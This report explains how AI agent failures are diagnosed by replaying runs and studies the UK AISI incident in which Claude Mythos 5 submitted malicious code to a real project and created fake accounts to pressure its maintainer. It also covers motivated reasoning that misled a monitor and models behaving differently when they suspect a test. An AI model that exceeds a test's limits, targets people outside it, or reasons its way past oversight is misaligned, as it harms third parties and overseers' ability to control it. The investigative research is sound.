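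On TraceElephant, the diagnosing agent matched 30.3 per cent of the human labels without replay and 33.3 per cent with it, a difference of about seven runs. Better records helped far more. The same kind of agent matched 17 per cent of the labels when it saw only the outputs of each step, and 30 per cent when it also saw the inputs and the system's configuration. A developer who can't replay runs may therefore still gain a lot by recording what each agent saw.

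### A damaged environment or a misleading history

An agent's mistake can cause later failures by changing the environment or by leaving misleading text in the conversation. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) compared these two possibilities in software maintenance. They arranged 304 real bugs into 100 sequences, in which later bugs affect some of the same code as earlier ones. Seven models worked through the sequences under three conditions.

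| Starting point for each bug | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Correct fixes for all earlier bugs, new conversation | 58.9% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes, new conversation | 36.5% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes and conversation | 36.9% |

The first two conditions differ only in the code, so the inherited code accounts for the drop of 22.4 percentage points. Success on the first bug in each sequence was about the same in every condition, as expected, because there were no earlier fixes. Success on later bugs rose slightly when the earlier fixes were correct, so the drop was not simply due to later bugs being harder. When the researchers could trace a later failure to a single file, earlier fixes had left out a necessary change about nine times as often as they had changed too much.

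Keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average, but this doesn't show that a misleading history is harmless. The conversation also contains useful information about the code, which may have offset any harm. GPT-5.5 fixed 46.8 per cent of bugs with the conversation and 42.2 per cent without it. The experiment didn't test correct code together with the agent's own earlier conversation, which would have separated the effect of the history from that of the damaged code.

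Jin and colleagues also looked at individual failures. With the simplest way of managing the conversation, agents working from their own code failed on later bugs 663 times. In 318 of these cases (48 per cent), the same model fixed the bug when it started from correct code. The researchers attribute these failures to the agent's earlier fixes. This figure is less reliable than the averages because a second run can succeed by chance. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of fixing a bug whatever code it inherited, 60 per cent of its failures would become successes on a second run from correct code, even if the earlier fixes had done no damage. Researchers would need to run each bug repeatedly to distinguish damage from chance.

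Replays also have to distinguish the agent's memory from its environment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that renamed an account in a staff directory when it only needed to search the directory. Restoring only the agent's memory would leave the account renamed, so the continuation would start from a situation that never occurred in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn of a similar mismatch when a researcher corrects the history but leaves the environment damaged. Editing the history alone measures the direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure an error's total effect, the researcher has to replay the run from the moment before the agent made the error.

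### Snapshots that did not replay the run

A snapshot that looks complete can still miss something. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in AgentCE-Bench, an environment for evaluating agents. They used a fixed program instead of a language model so that the model's randomness could not affect the results. Tool calls failed at random, either 5 or 20 per cent of the time. At 24 points, they saved a snapshot, restored it, and compared the continuation with the live run.

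The restored data matched the saved data exactly, yet the continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The environment uses a sequence of pseudo-random numbers to decide which calls fail. The snapshot did not include the live run's position in that sequence, so each restored copy started again from the beginning. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 continuations matched. Repeating the recorded actions from the start also gave 24 matches, because it used up the same random numbers.

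Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault. Five copies of each snapshot agreed in all 24 cases because they all started from the same wrong position. Using such copies in a replay experiment would also give false confidence, because when the environment supplies all the randomness, five runs with the same random numbers provide no more evidence than one.

The final grade never changed, because the program retried failed calls until they succeeded. The experiment therefore shows that a replay can take a different path unnoticed, but it does not show that the different path would have changed a diagnosis. A language model might instead respond to a failed call by trying another approach, which the researchers did not measure.

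As with reasoning traces, a replay needs to reuse the original run's random draws only when the claim is about that single run. New draws from the same distribution are enough to estimate an average success rate.

Restoring data can also fail outright. In a second environment, AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using a version it held in memory and raised no error. They noticed only because they had compared the restored state with the original.

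### The case for executed tests

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test the claim by running the agent. The same agent should continue from the same restored state with a history that differs only in the suspected respect. They describe four kinds of change:

- Correcting the errors in the history tests whether those errors did harm.
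- Attributing the same text to a different source, such as the user or a tool, tests the effect of its origin.
- Substituting neutral text of the same length tests whether length alone is the problem.
- Inserting an error where there was none tests whether such an error is enough to cause the behaviour.

Their proposed standard also requires a replay certificate, a measurement of how closely restored runs match the original system when nobody edits the history. For a claim about a single run, the certificate should report how often the restored and live runs agree exactly under the same random draws. For a claim about averages, it should show that their results agree within a margin the researchers set in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that none of the earlier replay methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay, DoVer, REFLECT and TraceElephant, reports such a measurement.

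The most obvious objection to replaying runs is the amount of computation and engineering it requires. ReplayRCA needs ten continuations to score one proposed repair. Redrawing every step of a 66-step run five times would take 330 continuations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's plan for comparing eight versions of the history uses 288 saved states with three runs of each version, or 6,912 runs per model. They estimate it would reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 10 percentage points or more, and they have not carried it out. Developers also have to build a way to save and restore runs, which Ma and colleagues found took considerable engineering work in both systems they used.

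The standard allows researchers to use a model that estimates causes without replaying each run, which takes less computation, provided that someone has checked its estimates against replays on a representative set of cases and reported its errors. Developers could then diagnose many failures from the logs and use replay only to check the model. They would need to check it again whenever the agents or tasks changed much.

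Commercial models are also difficult to replay exactly, because users can't control the servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. Four pairs are a very small sample, and the service may have ignored the seed. But Shah notes that hosted models can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, because a calculation's result can depend on which other requests the server is processing. Claims about a single run may therefore be untestable on such models, but researchers can still test claims about averages by running both versions many times, as long as the provider doesn't change the model in the meantime.

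More computing power doesn't make it possible to replay every action that affects the outside world. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services as limits on replay. A researcher can restore a test database, but can't unsend an email or have its recipient respond again with no memory of the first exchange. For such a run, replay can at most simulate the people and services involved, and the result will depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces their behaviour.

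## Investigations of a single decision after an incident

Incident investigators often have to rely on simulated replays. They start with one event that nobody designed as an experiment. They read the record for possible explanations, and they can test some of these by rebuilding the scenario and rerunning it with something changed.

### An attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer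 into accepting it, but caused no real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), which compares the two organisations' reports, adds that the model first tried permitted methods. Some tasks also had a configuration error that put the intended solution off-limits.

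Internet access was a counterfactual cause, since the model could not have reached the maintainer without it. But it doesn't explain why the model attacked someone outside the test, which is the question both reports focus on.

### Whether the model took its target to be simulated

In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. If that was why it attacked, the incident was a factual mistake, and better information should have prevented it. In August, AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

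In July, Anthropic had explained similar incidents in its own tests this way. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by having the model continue from an edited summary of its run. When the record of a long agent run grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers produced a summary of the run up to just before the model submitted its code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer had no connection to the test and that the attack would affect real people. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns while another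 program invented realistic tool results, so nothing it did reached the internet.

The clarifications did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it lacked the facts. An explicit prohibition made far more difference than any amount of information about the target. But editing what the model read did not always change what it concluded. In some runs, it noticed that the summary contradicted itself and still decided that the maintainer was simulated.

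The measure could also have missed a moderate drop in the model's inclination to attack, because it counted a run as an attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to at any point in 50 turns. The runs also began with the attack already under way, and the edited summary still listed further steps of the attack among the things to do next, so the model may partly have been following a written plan. The experiment therefore tested whether the model would stop attacking. Testing why it began would require a restart from before it had chosen a target. This difference may matter, since XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

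Reruns of the other incidents supported one explanation and cast doubt on another. Anthropic describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In another run, an internal research model stopped its attack immediately after realising that the target was real. In most reruns, however, the model carried on attacking, so the original stop may have been luck rather than a result of the realisation.

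Mythos 5 was also involved in one of these incidents. Evidence that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. This may be consistent with AISI's result, because a summary that contains 16 clarifications alongside a plan of attack is ambiguous.

### What the model answered when asked

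A second possibility is that Mythos 5 could not work out that the attack would do harm. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same edited summaries and asking it directly about the attack, instead of letting it continue the task. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when given the same information and left to work.

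Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

Mythos 5 could reach the right conclusion when asked, but its answers don't show that it had reached that conclusion during the attack, because the question itself may have prompted the thought. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. In many runs the model seems not to have considered such harm, and in others it considered it and attacked anyway. A missed check can help explain the attack only where the model didn't consider the harm, and even there nobody knows whether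 the check would have stopped it.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make the model behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of the training. What a model is told can also influence its answers. Investigating its own incident, Anthropic found Mythos 5 more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

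### Whether it was an honest misreading

The model might still have weighed its evidence fairly and reached the wrong answer. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it gave reasons for thinking not. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such files. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign of simulation, when the year really was 2026.

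Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason and counted them in the answers of several models. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model, including less capable ones, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged that the new evidence counted against this view in 18 of those runs and supported a connection to the test in only one.

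The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that its conclusions depended partly on whether they would let it finish the task. The one-sided errors support this less than they seem to, because the researchers compiled the list from answers they had already read, and a model that usually says "simulated" will mostly make mistakes in that direction. The drift during the attack is harder to explain as ordinary error.

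In its work on the separate Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic made a cleaner comparison by showing fresh copies of the model each tool result without the preceding record. These copies were much more likely than the original to take the results as signs of a real system. The model and the tool results were the same, so the difference must have come from the preceding record, including the task and the work already done on it.

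If the reasoning was biased in this way, it resembles the statements about survival in the blackmail experiments, which read like a motive but hardly affected the decision. Such reasoning can still cause harm by misleading a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the separate incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### Where the two reports differ

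According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models were much less aggressive. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved less aggressively because they detected that they were being tested.

AISI's doubt comes from a larger experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security tasks and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test. They also classified the reasons models gave in their reasoning for not trying.

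| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
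| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had been easier. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2 per cent of Mythos 5's runs, but far more often in those of the newer Claude models. The newer models' low scores could therefore reflect better training, caution under observation, or both.

In its September assessment, Anthropic separately reports that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation not used in the training. This makes it plausible that training improved the newer models, but it does not show how they would behave in a real incident. Testing that would require scenarios that the models do not recognise as tests, and these are becoming harder to build. In 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs, for example, its output stated that the tool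 results were fabricated.

### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

The experiments with edited summaries all use the same principle. If a mistaken view of the target explains the attack, correcting that view should stop the attack. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a general standard, by which a good explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on altered inputs. For example, if misleading parameter names explain a coding error by Google's model Gemma, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

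Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour and tests explanations automatically:

1. The target model answers each of a set of prompts 30 times.
2. A second model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, has the target model answer again, and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
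4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits. They do not treat the explanations as correct, since a language model wrote them and may have left out important causes.

The researchers used these effects as an answer key to test whether tools that read a model's activations help explain its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some trials, it could consult one of three tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. This result held for two target models and for predicting models from three families.

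The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, one tool's output described Gemma as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped to identify the misleading names. Other readings omitted important information or were misleading. They usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never explained how the feature led to the behaviour.

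Incident reports often make causal claims about a model's reasoning. If investigators write that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy", readers will take this to mean that it would not have bypassed the permissions if it had not seen the bypass that way. Karvonen and colleagues argue that activation readings are only suggestive evidence for such a claim until someone tests it by changing the prompt or the activations. They add that most behaviours in their study were simple, so the tools might do better on deliberate deception. The same caution applies to the weak evidence from Mythos 5's activations, in a separate incident, that its statements were more confident than its internal state.

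The standard is useful partly because it shows which explanations still need a proper test. The simulation explanation led to a clear prediction, which failed. Motivated reasoning fits that failure, but it would also have fitted many other results. If a wish to finish the task distorted the model's reasoning, giving the model a permitted way to finish should make it less likely to call the maintainer simulated. One result already fits the motivated reasoning explanation poorly, because the clarifications included a note that the attack would not reach the hidden data, though the model may have disbelieved the note.

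Two explanations can both pass such tests if they predict the same results for every edit tried. Choosing between them requires an edit for which their predictions differ. Small effects are also easy to miss with only 30 answers before an edit and 30 after it.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging whether a hint had affected their answer, although the training contained no questions with hints. A model trained this way might give investigators more useful answers, which they could check by running the edited prompt.

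### What one case can support

Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 reruns with every clarification in place, so the reruns are quite informative about the late decision to continue. Even so, a true attack rate of 89 per cent would produce 25 attacks in a row about one time in 20. The earlier decision to target this maintainer is much less clear. Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 original runs, and the edited summaries don't show why this run went differently.

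The rebuilt scenario may also have differed from the original in ways that affected the result. Nobody can measure how faithful the replay was, because nobody could check the simulated tool results against what the real maintainer and services would have returned. In a further test, Järviniemi and colleagues told models to investigate whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 always concluded that the maintainer was simulated. The environment in that test was in fact simulated, so it is unclear what a fair reader of the evidence should have concluded.

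Investigators can only test the explanations they think of. AISI's researchers based some of the clarifications on the model's stated reasons, and they chose to study its alignment rather than the design of the test. Both organisations had a stake in the answer, since Anthropic trained the model and AISI ran the test. They shared findings while they worked, so they did not reach their shared conclusions fully independently. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review.

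Investigators cannot test the effect of training by rerunning the model, because every rerun starts from the same finished model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded reasoning that reached convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some of its reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training did not directly reward it. To find the cause, researchers would have to train copies of the model differently and compare their behavior.
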